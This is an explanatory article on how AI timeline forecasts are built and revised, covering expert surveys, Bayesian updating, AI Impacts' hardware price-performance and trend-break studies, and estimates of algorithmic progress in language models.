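# Updating AI timeline forecasts from historical trends, expert surveys and prediction markets

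## What a timeline forecast is and how evidence changes it

An AI timeline forecast is a set of probabilities over the dates by which artificial intelligence might reach a stated level. The usual levels are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most work, and transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Governments, laboratories and charitable funders consult these forecasts when deciding what to prepare for and how soon. Forecasters revise them as evidence comes in, chiefly from graphs of past progress, surveys of AI researchers, and forecasting sites and betting markets, but they have no agreed procedure for doing so. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, concede that nobody has an established method for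 making these judgments well, so forecasters have to combine several noisy methods.

### A curve over dates

If T is the date on which AI first reaches the chosen level, the forecast is the function F(t) = P(T ≤ t), the probability that this happens by date t. F never falls as t increases. It need not reach 100%, because a forecaster may think that the event will never happen. F(2040) − F(2030) is the probability that the event falls between those two dates. The median, which newspapers usually quote, is the date at which F crosses 50%.

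Hardly anyone writes out a whole curve. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points on it, either the years by which they would put the probability at 10%, 50% and 90%, or the probabilities for three fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves that start at zero in the present and climb toward 100%, to each person's three points and averaged the fitted curves. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Because a gamma curve always climbs toward 100%, it can't represent a belief that the event may never happen. The average curve may also match no respondent's view. If half the respondents were certain of a date before 2035 and the other half certain of a date after 2080, the average would stay at 50% for the 45 years in between, when no respondent expected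 the event to happen.

A median leaves out most of the information in a forecast. Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 2045, but one puts a 20% probability on the event happening by 2030 and the other puts 2%. An official who must decide whether to have safeguards ready by 2030 would draw very different conclusions from the two forecasts, but couldn't see the difference from the medians alone.

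Real surveys contain milder versions of this. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), AI specialists' median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machines were 2035, 2061 and 2109, and roboticists' were 2033, 2065 and 2118. The roboticists gave an earlier year for 10%, though the two-year difference may be noise, and later years for 50% and 90%.

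*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports 352 researchers' answers to a 2016 survey that included a question about when machines could do every human occupation. The 10% date was 20 years away, in 2036, and the 50% date was 122 years away, in 2138. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, those dates were 2037 and 2116. The median had moved 22 years earlier and the 10% date one year later, so "timelines have shortened" is accurate for the middle of the forecast but not for its early part.

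### Dates for different events

Before comparing two forecasts, one has to check that they are about the same event. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the latest round of that survey series, the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

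Much AI forecasting covers only work that a person could do remotely at a computer. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 definition of an AI that matches top human experts is one example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, summarises it as the capacity to automate almost all remote cognitive work. Such a system would not have to be able to wire a house, but HLMI would, and the researchers in the 2023 survey expected it to take another 17 years before machines could do that. A person can therefore expect the remote-work milestone around 2030 and HLMI in the 2040s without contradiction.

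*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) forecasts something narrower still, AI performance on text-based job tasks. Experienced workers graded AI output on thousands of these tasks, and the paper projects that by 2030, if recent trends persist, leading language models will complete most of them at minimally sufficient quality with 88% to 97% success. That doesn't contradict a 2042 date for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much higher bar than minimally sufficient work on text-based tasks.

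An event that cannot happen without another can't be more likely than the other by any given year. For example, anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 must give the automation of remote work at least 50% by then. The surveyed researchers' forecasts for HLMI and FAOL are inconsistent with this rule. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the FAOL curve should be level with or above the HLMI curve. But the researchers put FAOL decades later. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suspect a framing effect, in which a question's wording, rather than its content, changes the answers. Differences between the events being forecast explain some disagreements over dates, but they don't obviously explain this one.

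Forecasts that use the same label can also refer to different milestones. For most respondents to a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the same initials, HLMI, for machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This standard is easier to meet than one that covers every task, and it has no condition about cost.

Forecasters also differ in which stage of a technology they are predicting. In their review, Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, its deployment in ordinary products, and the start of measurable effects on society. An engineer who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. The gaps between stages can be long. Studies of American factory electrification that the review cites put the lag between first adoption and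 sector-wide productivity gains at two to four decades. The review needs some care as a source because language models drafted most of its text, which human researchers then checked and revised. For example, it describes full automation of labor (FAOL) as requiring economic deployment, whereas Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

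Once the event is fixed, Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far a new observation should move the curve. The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p, so 20% is 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

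Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to AGI by 2035, and an AI system then completes a months-long engineering project without help, earlier than most people expected. The forecaster judges that this had a 30% chance of happening by now if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 15% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds of AGI by 2035 double from 1:4 to 1:2, and the probability rises to 33%. Chances of 2% and 1% would have led to the same update, because only the ratio matters. Even a very rare and striking observation favours neither hypothesis if it was equally likely under both.

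The method also works for the whole curve. The forecaster divides the future into periods and estimates how probable the observation would be if the event fell in each one. The forecaster then multiplies each period's prior probability by that estimate and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The figures below are invented.

| Period in which AGI arrives | Probability before | Chance of the observation | Product | Probability after |
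|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 21% |
| 2030s | 25% | 40% | 10.0% | 34% |
| 2040s or 2050s | 30% | 20% | 6.0% | 21% |
| 2060 or later, or never | 35% | 20% | 7.0% | 24% |

Before the observation, the curve reached 35% by the end of the 2030s, and the median was in the 2040s or 2050s. Afterwards, the curve reaches 55% by the same date, and the median is in the 2030s. The arithmetic is easy, but the third column is hard to fill in because its entries are judgments that nobody can look up. Two people who agree on every measured fact may fill it in differently.

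### Why only surprises should move a forecast

Suppose that some measure of AI progress has doubled every year for a decade, and that this year it doubles again. The new doubling is only weak evidence for a short timeline, because someone who expected AGI late would probably have expected it too. If the doubling had a 95% chance of happening if AGI is coming by 2035 and an 80% chance if it is not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and a 20% forecast of AGI by 2035 rises to 23%. If the trend had broken, the ratio would have been 5% to 20%, or one quarter, and the forecast would have dropped to 6%.

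These two possible results balance exactly. On the forecaster's own figures the trend had an 83% chance of continuing (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80%) and a 17% chance of breaking. Weight the two later forecasts by those chances, 0.83 × 22.9% + 0.17 × 5.9%, and the answer is 20%, the forecast held at the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives the general law in a line. For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

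P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's probability, and the right side is the average of the probabilities one might hold after looking. Statisticians call this equality the law of total expectation, and LessWrong's *conservation of expected evidence* also gives the name law of iterated expectations. Yudkowsky takes his example of a violation from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote in 1631 about the logic of their trials. A bad life proved the accused guilty, but so did a good one, since witches supposedly took care to seem virtuous. A forecaster reasons the same way if they count a spectacular model release as a sign that AGI is near and a quiet year as a sign that the laboratories are hiding something.

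Under this law, someone who feels sure that next year's models will bring their timeline forecast forward already has reason to bring it forward now. The law also limits how likely one can coherently think a large change in one's forecast is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing in 2023 about the risk of catastrophe from AI, notes that a person who puts the risk at 1% should think it less than 10% likely that their estimate will ever reach 10%, since a larger chance would by itself raise the average of their possible future estimates above 1%. By the same reasoning, a person who gives AGI by 2035 a 5% chance should think it at most 10% likely that they will ever raise that estimate to 50%.

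The next revision to a forecast need not be equally likely to go up or down. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, discusses forecasts of whether an event that could come at any time will happen before a given date. On most days nothing happens, and the forecast should fall slightly because less time is left, but there is a small chance that the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. Suppose the event has a 5% chance of happening in each year that begins without it. The probability that it happens within ten years is 40%. After one year without it, the probability that it happens in the remaining nine is 37%. The average of the two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 37%, which is again 40%. The expected change is therefore zero, even though the forecast has a 95% chance of falling. *Updating on the passage of time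 and conditional prediction*, a post from August 2022, explains that time passing without the event is often evidence in itself.

A forecaster's median can keep moving later even if the forecaster has made no mistake. In that example, the median is always about 13 and a half years away, so each year without AGI pushes it back by a year. The law applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as "AGI by 2035", and doesn't imply that the median will stay the same on average. This is another reason to consider the whole curve.

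### AI Impacts and the three families of evidence

Estimating likelihood ratios requires data, and for a long time few people collected any for this purpose. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014, was one of the first organisations to try. It grew out of an experiment in ranking charitable causes by structured argument. The founders turned to AI when they saw how little anyone had researched or documented the considerations. In January 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Grace worked part-time, used a donation to rebuild the project's website (MIRI, *An improved "AI Impacts" website*, 2015).

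Grace (2015), in *The AI Impacts Blog*, wrote that AI Impacts was based on the premises that the details of how human-level AI arrives affect what people should do ("Seven years to prepare is very different from seventy years to prepare") and that available data can improve guesses about those details. She described the site as something like a brief encyclopedia, with a growing set of pages that each address one narrow question and are revised as the evidence changes.

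AI Impacts publishes pages on trends, such as *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compares four earlier efforts to measure how much computing power a dollar buys. It also studies how often technologies leap ahead of their past rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search for such leaps in 37 technological trends. AI Impacts' best-known work is its series of surveys of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

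Trends and surveys are two of the three main kinds of evidence about timelines. A trend in hardware, algorithms or measured capability describes the past, so to get a date from it, a forecaster must also estimate what level of the measured quantity would suffice for AGI. That estimate usually adds more uncertainty to the date than the trend does. Surveys provide dates directly, but their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, as Grace and colleagues say of their own respondents.

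The third family consists of forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Forecasting platforms pool people's stated probabilities and score them afterwards. In prediction markets, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Both need resolution criteria, which are written conditions that decide how a question is settled. Sarma and colleagues suspect that these criteria make the forecast dates earlier than those from surveys, because an event concrete enough for a judge to verify tends to be easier to achieve than AGI in the broad sense.

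Forecasters can also use Bayes' rule to update on a survey median or a market price. If the median answer in a survey of researchers is 2042, a forecaster can estimate how much more probable that answer would be if AGI were coming by 2035 than if it were not. This ratio may be close to 1 if researchers would say much the same in either case. If market traders had read the survey, multiplying this ratio by a second one from the market would count some evidence twice.

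## AI Impacts' graphs of computing cost and of breaks in trends

Cheaper computation lets developers train larger AI models for the same money, so people have long used the falling price of computing to guess when AI will arrive. They plot price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per dollar. A floating-point operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. AI Impacts says the trend is worth watching because forecasts of when AI hardware will become cheap will be wrong if prices depart from their long-run path.

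### How a list of chips becomes a doubling time

To draw the graph, a researcher takes each chip's peak speed from its specification sheet, divides it by the price in inflation-adjusted dollars and plots the result against the date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so every tenfold gain takes up the same height and steady percentage growth looks like a straight line. Fitting the line means choosing a and b in

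log₁₀(price-performance) = a + b × year

With a slope b of 0.13, price-performance grows tenfold every 1/0.13 = 7.7 years and doubles every 0.301/0.13 = 2.3 years. If a source gives annual growth g instead, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), so price-performance that grows 49% a year doubles every 1.74 years.

The choice of chips can change the measured trend. *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a 2022 study by the AI data research group Epoch AI, covers 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. AI developers adopted these chips for training models. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all 470 GPUs, every 2.95 years among those that offered the most per dollar in each month, and every 2.07 years among 26 models common in machine-learning research. Epoch AI suspects that the research GPUs improved faster partly because laboratories moved to better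 chips over time, which would reflect a change in what they bought rather than in the hardware available.

Numerical precision matters more. A chip can store a number in 32 bits (single precision), 16 bits (half precision) or fewer, and it calculates faster with fewer bits. Machine learning tolerates the loss of accuracy well, so manufacturers have added circuits called tensor cores that multiply grids of low-precision numbers quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit on tensor cores speeds up the same chip about eightfold on average. Precision can also change which chip is the best value. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX offered the most 32-bit computation per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 was about ten times better value with 4-bit numbers. A graph confined to 32-bit arithmetic misses these gains, but changing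 precision partway through a graph makes a one-off gain look like ongoing growth.

Chip prices are also hard to establish. Manufacturers publish launch prices, but shops discount older chips, large buyers negotiate in private, and Google for years only rented out its own AI chips. For chips without a usable launch price, Epoch AI started from Google's cloud rental price and assumed that 40% of it was profit. Inflation is a smaller problem over short periods. In Epoch's newest series, growth is 45% a year before adjusting for inflation and 49% after.

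### The long series and their common ancestor

The longest series that AI Impacts compiled in 2015 comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) estimated that computer power grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, or tenfold about every five years. It had grown perhaps tenfold in the whole century before the Second World War, so a trend line that starts in 1850 is much flatter than one that starts in 1940.

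The revised version of Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) covers 253 devices. No single task was measured across the whole period, so the paper compares early machines by how fast they add, mid-century computers by a formula that includes memory and word size, and modern ones by suites of test programs. Nordhaus linked these measures into one index on which a person calculating by hand scores 1. The slope of the index therefore depends partly on how he linked them.

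Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a different collection of prices in their 2008 study of what it would take to emulate a brain on a computer, and they measured performance in two ways. Instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95% interval 5.3 to 5.9), and FLOP/s per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years (6.5 to 9.2). The intervals don't overlap, so the estimated growth rate depended on the measure of performance.

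Luke Muehlhauser and his co-author Rieber extended another series to 2014 and found tenfold growth about every five years, close to Nordhaus's result. The agreement adds less support than two independent results would because, as AI Impacts points out, both series drew largely on data gathered by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The fourth source, a Wikipedia table, gave tenfold growth every four years but had only two entries from before 1990. AI Impacts tried for half an hour to verify the table's 2015 entry but couldn't; the price was less than a tenth of any it could find elsewhere. It therefore adopted Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that FLOP/s per dollar grows tenfold every 7.7 years over the long run.

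More recent prices seemed to be falling more slowly. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, from 2017, found that computing power per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold in 12. In *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, AI Impacts acknowledged that the new prices did not line up with extrapolations of the old trends, perhaps because of bad conversions between metrics, and that errors might remain in "this cursed investigation".

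### Estimates since 2019

Asya Bergal then led a more careful attempt at AI Impacts. *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) used 38,138 retail prices for 352 GPUs. The team dropped the cheapest 5% of offers in each short period to exclude one-off bargains, then fitted a line through the cheapest that remained. At the resulting rate, the price of single-precision computation would take 17 years to fall to a tenth of its starting level. The same fall would take 10 years for half precision and 5 years for the fused multiply-add operations that tensor cores perform. Low-precision prices may have fallen faster partly because they were catching up, as designers gave more of each chip to low-precision circuits. Launch prices gave 12.5 years for single precision instead of 17, and different starting dates explain only part of that gap.

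Ordinary processors (CPUs) also improved slowly. Bergal's *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price* found that scores per dollar on a standard speed test rose about 16% a year between 2006 and 2020, a rate equivalent to a tenfold increase in roughly 16 years.

Two AI Impacts entries in the comparison table of Epoch AI's 2022 study can mislead readers. The table credits AI Impacts (2019) with a CPU doubling time of 2.32 years, but that figure comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 7.7 years for a tenfold gain, which ends in 2008. Bergal quoted it to contrast with her own estimate, which implies a doubling time of nearly five years. For AI Impacts' single-precision GPUs, the table gives a doubling time of 4.4 years, or 14.7 years for a tenfold gain, which lies between the launch-price and retail-price results. AI Impacts' preferred estimate of 17 years for a tenfold gain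 implies a doubling time of 5.1 years.

Epoch AI concluded in 2022 that about 2.5 years was right for GPUs and that anything below 2 or above 3 was implausible. Its latest figure is below that range. Epoch AI now estimates growth of 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, but it arrives there by another route. It takes all the AI chips sold in a quarter, from a list of 24 models, and divides their combined performance by the total spent on them:

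performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

Popular chips therefore count for more than rare ones. Performance is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same score for both. The series therefore understates the speed a laboratory gains by switching to shorter numbers.

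The data cover only twelve quarters, and most of the growth came from one product cycle. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then close to 100% a year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth by a factor of about 2.5, or 40% a year. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

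The speed of individual chips shows no comparable acceleration. Epoch AI's *Peak performance hardware on different precisions*, which covers chips released up to August 2025, shows 16-bit performance growing 36% a year, or doubling every 2.3 years. That series leaves out price, so it doesn't refute the 49% figure, but it is a reason to doubt that hardware progress has permanently sped up.

### A thousandfold gain in 17, 23 or 44 years

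Suppose an AI system would be affordable if computing were 1,000 times cheaper. That would take about ten doublings of computing per dollar, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Ten doublings take 44 years at a doubling time of 4.4 years, 23 years at 2.32 years, and 17 years at 1.74 years. Counting from the end of 2025, computing would become 1,000 times cheaper in 2069, 2049 or 2043.

| Series | What it measures | Period | Doubling time | 1,000-fold gain |
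|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | CPU-based computers, FLOP/s per dollar | 1940–2008 | 2.32 years | 23 years |
| Bergal | CPUs, speed-test score per dollar | 2006–2020 | 4.8 years | 48 years |
| AI Impacts | GPUs, single precision, retail price | 2011–2020 | 5.1 years | 51 years |
| The same GPU series as Epoch AI lists it | GPUs, single precision | to 2020 | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| AI Impacts | GPUs, half precision, retail price | 2015–2020 | 3.0 years | 30 years |
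| Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, single precision | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 25 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | 1.74 years | 17 years |

The 44-year estimate comes from data on graphics chips at single precision, the 23-year estimate from general-purpose computers over seven decades, and the 17-year estimate from AI chips that companies have recently bought. An average of the three would not describe any of these. The recent purchases are the closest match for a forecast about AI, but Epoch AI's 90% interval for that estimate runs from 14 to 22 years and doesn't account for the possibility that Blackwell was an unusually good generation. The better-matched evidence seems to support a range of 17 to 25 years.

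All of these figures also rest on the assumption that the line on the log graph is straight. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, plotted 150 computers and put the doubling time at two years in the 1950s but only one year by the late 1990s. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* likewise finds that performance improves faster than exponentially over long spans. On that view, the doubling time looks constant only when the period examined is too short to show the curve steepening.

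*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023) projects that price-performance will improve about 10-fold by 2030 if growth is exponential and roughly 1,000-fold if it is super-exponential. Commenters objected that transistors are approaching atomic size and that nobody had given a theoretical reason for super-exponential growth. The author replied that prices can fall even when chips don't get faster. So far the data support the commenters. The post put the doubling time at 0.93 years and shrinking, which implied at least a sevenfold gain between early 2023 and late 2025, but Epoch AI measured about 2.5-fold. The comparison is rough because the post tracks individual well-priced chips, while Epoch AI tracks average purchases.

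### Why the graph gives no date for AI

To turn the graph into a date, a forecaster has to add a budget (B) as well as the computing speed that the AI needs (R). If P is today's speed per dollar, then

years to wait = doubling time × log₂(R / (B × P))

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, took R from an estimate of the human brain's processing power and predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach it in the 2020s. Grace (2015) found that AI Impacts' price data agreed well with Moravec's graph but read an earlier date from it, because she expected somebody to build an AI by the time it cost around $1 million. The two budgets differ by a factor of 1,000, so the two dates are ten doublings apart, as in the previous example. At the one-year doubling time that Moravec saw in the 1990s, he and Grace disagree by ten years even though they accept the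 same prices.

Errors in R matter just as much. If the true requirement is ten times larger than assumed, the date slips by 3.3 doublings, or about 6 years at a doubling time of 1.74 years and about 15 years at 4.4. Estimates of the computation that transformative AI needs differ by many orders of magnitude. The formula also gives only the date when the hardware becomes affordable, and transformative AI would arrive later if nobody knew how to program it by then.

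### How often trends break

An extrapolation can also fail because something new leaps ahead of the line. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the full account of the search that Grace reported on in 2020, covers 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to particle accelerators. The team measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate:

size of break = progress since the last data point / past progress per year − years elapsed

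In AI Impacts' example, a quantity was 600 five years ago, had been growing by 2 a year and is now 800. The gain of 200 is 100 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and 5 years have passed, so the break is 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden century's worth of progress counts as no break. AI Impacts called a break substantial at 10 years and large at 100. They called it robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend had been clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

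AI Impacts found 88 substantial breaks, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 were caused by ten events, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one of them. By AI Impacts' measure, the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead. It is much less clear whether nuclear weapons made explosive power any cheaper at first.

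That contrast fits a pattern across the data. Large breaks, robust or not, were concentrated in single features of products, such as a building's height or a ship's size, and were rare in measures closer to what people wanted from the technology.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a large break | Large breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 11 | 32 |
| Basic physical quantity | 8 | 3 | 3 |
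| How well a product does its job | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Price-performance is more like the lower rows than the top one, since buyers care about it directly and manufacturers compete on it. But the sample is small, so even if a third of all such trends had large breaks, a sample of six would include none about 9% of the time.

AI Impacts reports that the average trend had 0.001 large, robust breaks per year, which implies about a 2% chance of such a break over the 17 years of the thousandfold example. It also reports that these breaks made up 1.4% of new data points, which implies a 21% chance over the same 17 years for a trend that gains one data point a year. The two base rates come from the same cases and differ because many of the series span centuries but contain few records. Neither applies directly to computer chips, which get new data points every few months.

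### Does the choice of cases spoil the result?

To find breaks in trends, the AI Impacts team gathered about 90 suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt jumps (AI Impacts, 2019). About 50 remained unexamined, and the team had no formal procedure for choosing which ones to take up. The team treats the frequencies of breaks it found as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

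*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, finds big breaks in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%, somewhat lower than AI Impacts' 32%. It assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. The one-third is a guess, but it suggests how much of the 32% may come from looking for dramatic cases. The 32% is also somewhat biased downward, because AI Impacts followed certain trends for only short periods and could have missed breaks outside them.

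The number of breaks also depends on the curve the researchers expected. The size of Royal Navy warships shows 17 substantial breaks across two measures when compared with linear or exponential growth, but none when compared with a hyperbolic curve, which steepens as it goes. Anyone who believes computing follows a steepening curve would similarly see fewer breaks in its history.

Years of progress are an awkward unit for measuring breaks in a trend that grows as fast as computing. At 49% a year, a ten-year break is a 54-fold gain, and a hundred-year break is a gain of about 10¹⁷, more than any plausible invention would produce. The eightfold speed-up from 16-bit tensor cores equals about five years of progress at that rate, so it would not count as even a moderate break, though it could make an AI system affordable five years sooner. The same caution applies to two AI trends in the investigation.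 The ratings of the best chess programs had no ten-year break between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition had none in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that brought deep learning to prominence, won the field's main contest, but the trend before AlexNet consisted of two years of results.

The investigation counts only leaps forward, but progress in computing prices has also slowed at times. In the data that AI Impacts compiled, Nordhaus's growth rate was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and around 80% in the 1980s and 1990s. After that, the time for a tenfold gain rose from about 4 years to between 10 and 16. These changes were gradual, but any of them would have moved the date of a thousandfold gain by a decade or more. A forecaster who extends today's 49% annual growth for 17 years should worry more about gradual changes like these than about a sudden leap like the one the telegraph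 brought.

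## Algorithmic progress and the biological anchors forecast

A given level of AI performance becomes cheaper to reach partly because chips get cheaper and partly because better training methods and data reduce the computation that training requires. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress, and by most estimates, it is faster than the fall in hardware prices. They measure it by choosing a fixed level of performance, finding the least training computation anyone had used to reach it by each date, and calculating how fast that figure falls. Training computation here means the total number of operations (FLOP), not operations per second (FLOP/s).

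### From image recognition to language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took the 2012 network AlexNet as their fixed standard. AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, the field's main test. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the computation each had used when it first did as well:

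training computation = FLOP per image × images per pass × passes through the data

The computation needed to train a neural network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. It halved every 16 months, so efficiency improved about 1.7-fold a year. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 22 times fewer passes through the data than AlexNet and half as much computation per pass.

Small choices affect this result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the choice of standard matters too. If the standard is easy, early networks can reach it with a little more computation, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. If early networks could barely reach it with any amount of computation, algorithms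 seem to explain almost everything.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, avoided a single standard by fitting one equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation relates a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to its number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside it) and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

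E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The researchers then assumed that each year multiplies N and D by constant factors, as if developers had bigger models and more data than they did. In the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), so algorithms become roughly 3 times as efficient each year. Over those years, growth in computation still improved language models more than better algorithms did.

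The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any one time. Anson Ho, first author of the study, calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of the literature. He cites Parker Whitfill's calculation that the true rate could be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval around the 3-fold estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

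### Two higher estimates from December 2025

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models on a single scale of capability, which they built from scores on 38 tests. They then described each model by

C = k × log F + b

where C is its capability and F its training computation. The slope k is the amount of capability that extra computation buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data for only three such families, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA. The average slope was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

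The estimate therefore depends heavily on twelve LLaMA models. The slope from the LLaMA 2 family implies algorithmic progress of 4× per year, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 implies 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. He took twelve scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, and tracked the least computation that any model had needed to reach each one between 2023 and 2025. The median rate of decline across the scores was 16× per year, and an average using weights he set by judgment was about 60× per year.

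Scher's results range from 2 times a year at one score to 30,000 times a year at another. The 30,000 figure comes from a series that begins with Grok 3, for which xAI used an unusually large amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less about a week later, which is too short a time for algorithms to have improved that much. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model lowers the weighted average to 44 but doesn't change the median. Scher's overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

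His title refers to catch-up progress, which is how fast developers learn to reproduce a capability that somebody has already reached. These developers have help that the pioneer lacked, notably distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training computation, but that 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT itself. Catch-up progress indicates how soon rivals could match today's best model. A timeline forecast depends on how much improved algorithms help the leading developer reach a level that nobody has reached, and distillation helps little with that.

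DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about 66 on the index in September 2025, and Scher also predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with a twentieth of the computation DeepSeek's model used. A commenter who thought the method unreliable predicted about a thirteenth. They disagreed much less about the next year's data than about whether such data measure algorithmic progress. Scoring the two predictions will require the version of the index on which they were made, because Scher expected its mix of tests to change.

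Ho's own best guess is a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Other estimates cluster nearer 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 8-month halving time with a guess of a 4-fold yearly gain by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and with a 3-fold yearly gain that other researchers inferred from the falling price of using models. These are estimates of different quantities, so their similarity is weak evidence for any of them.

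### Whether the gains depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by taking a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replacing its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components had saved less than half the computation. Together with the move to Transformers, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain.

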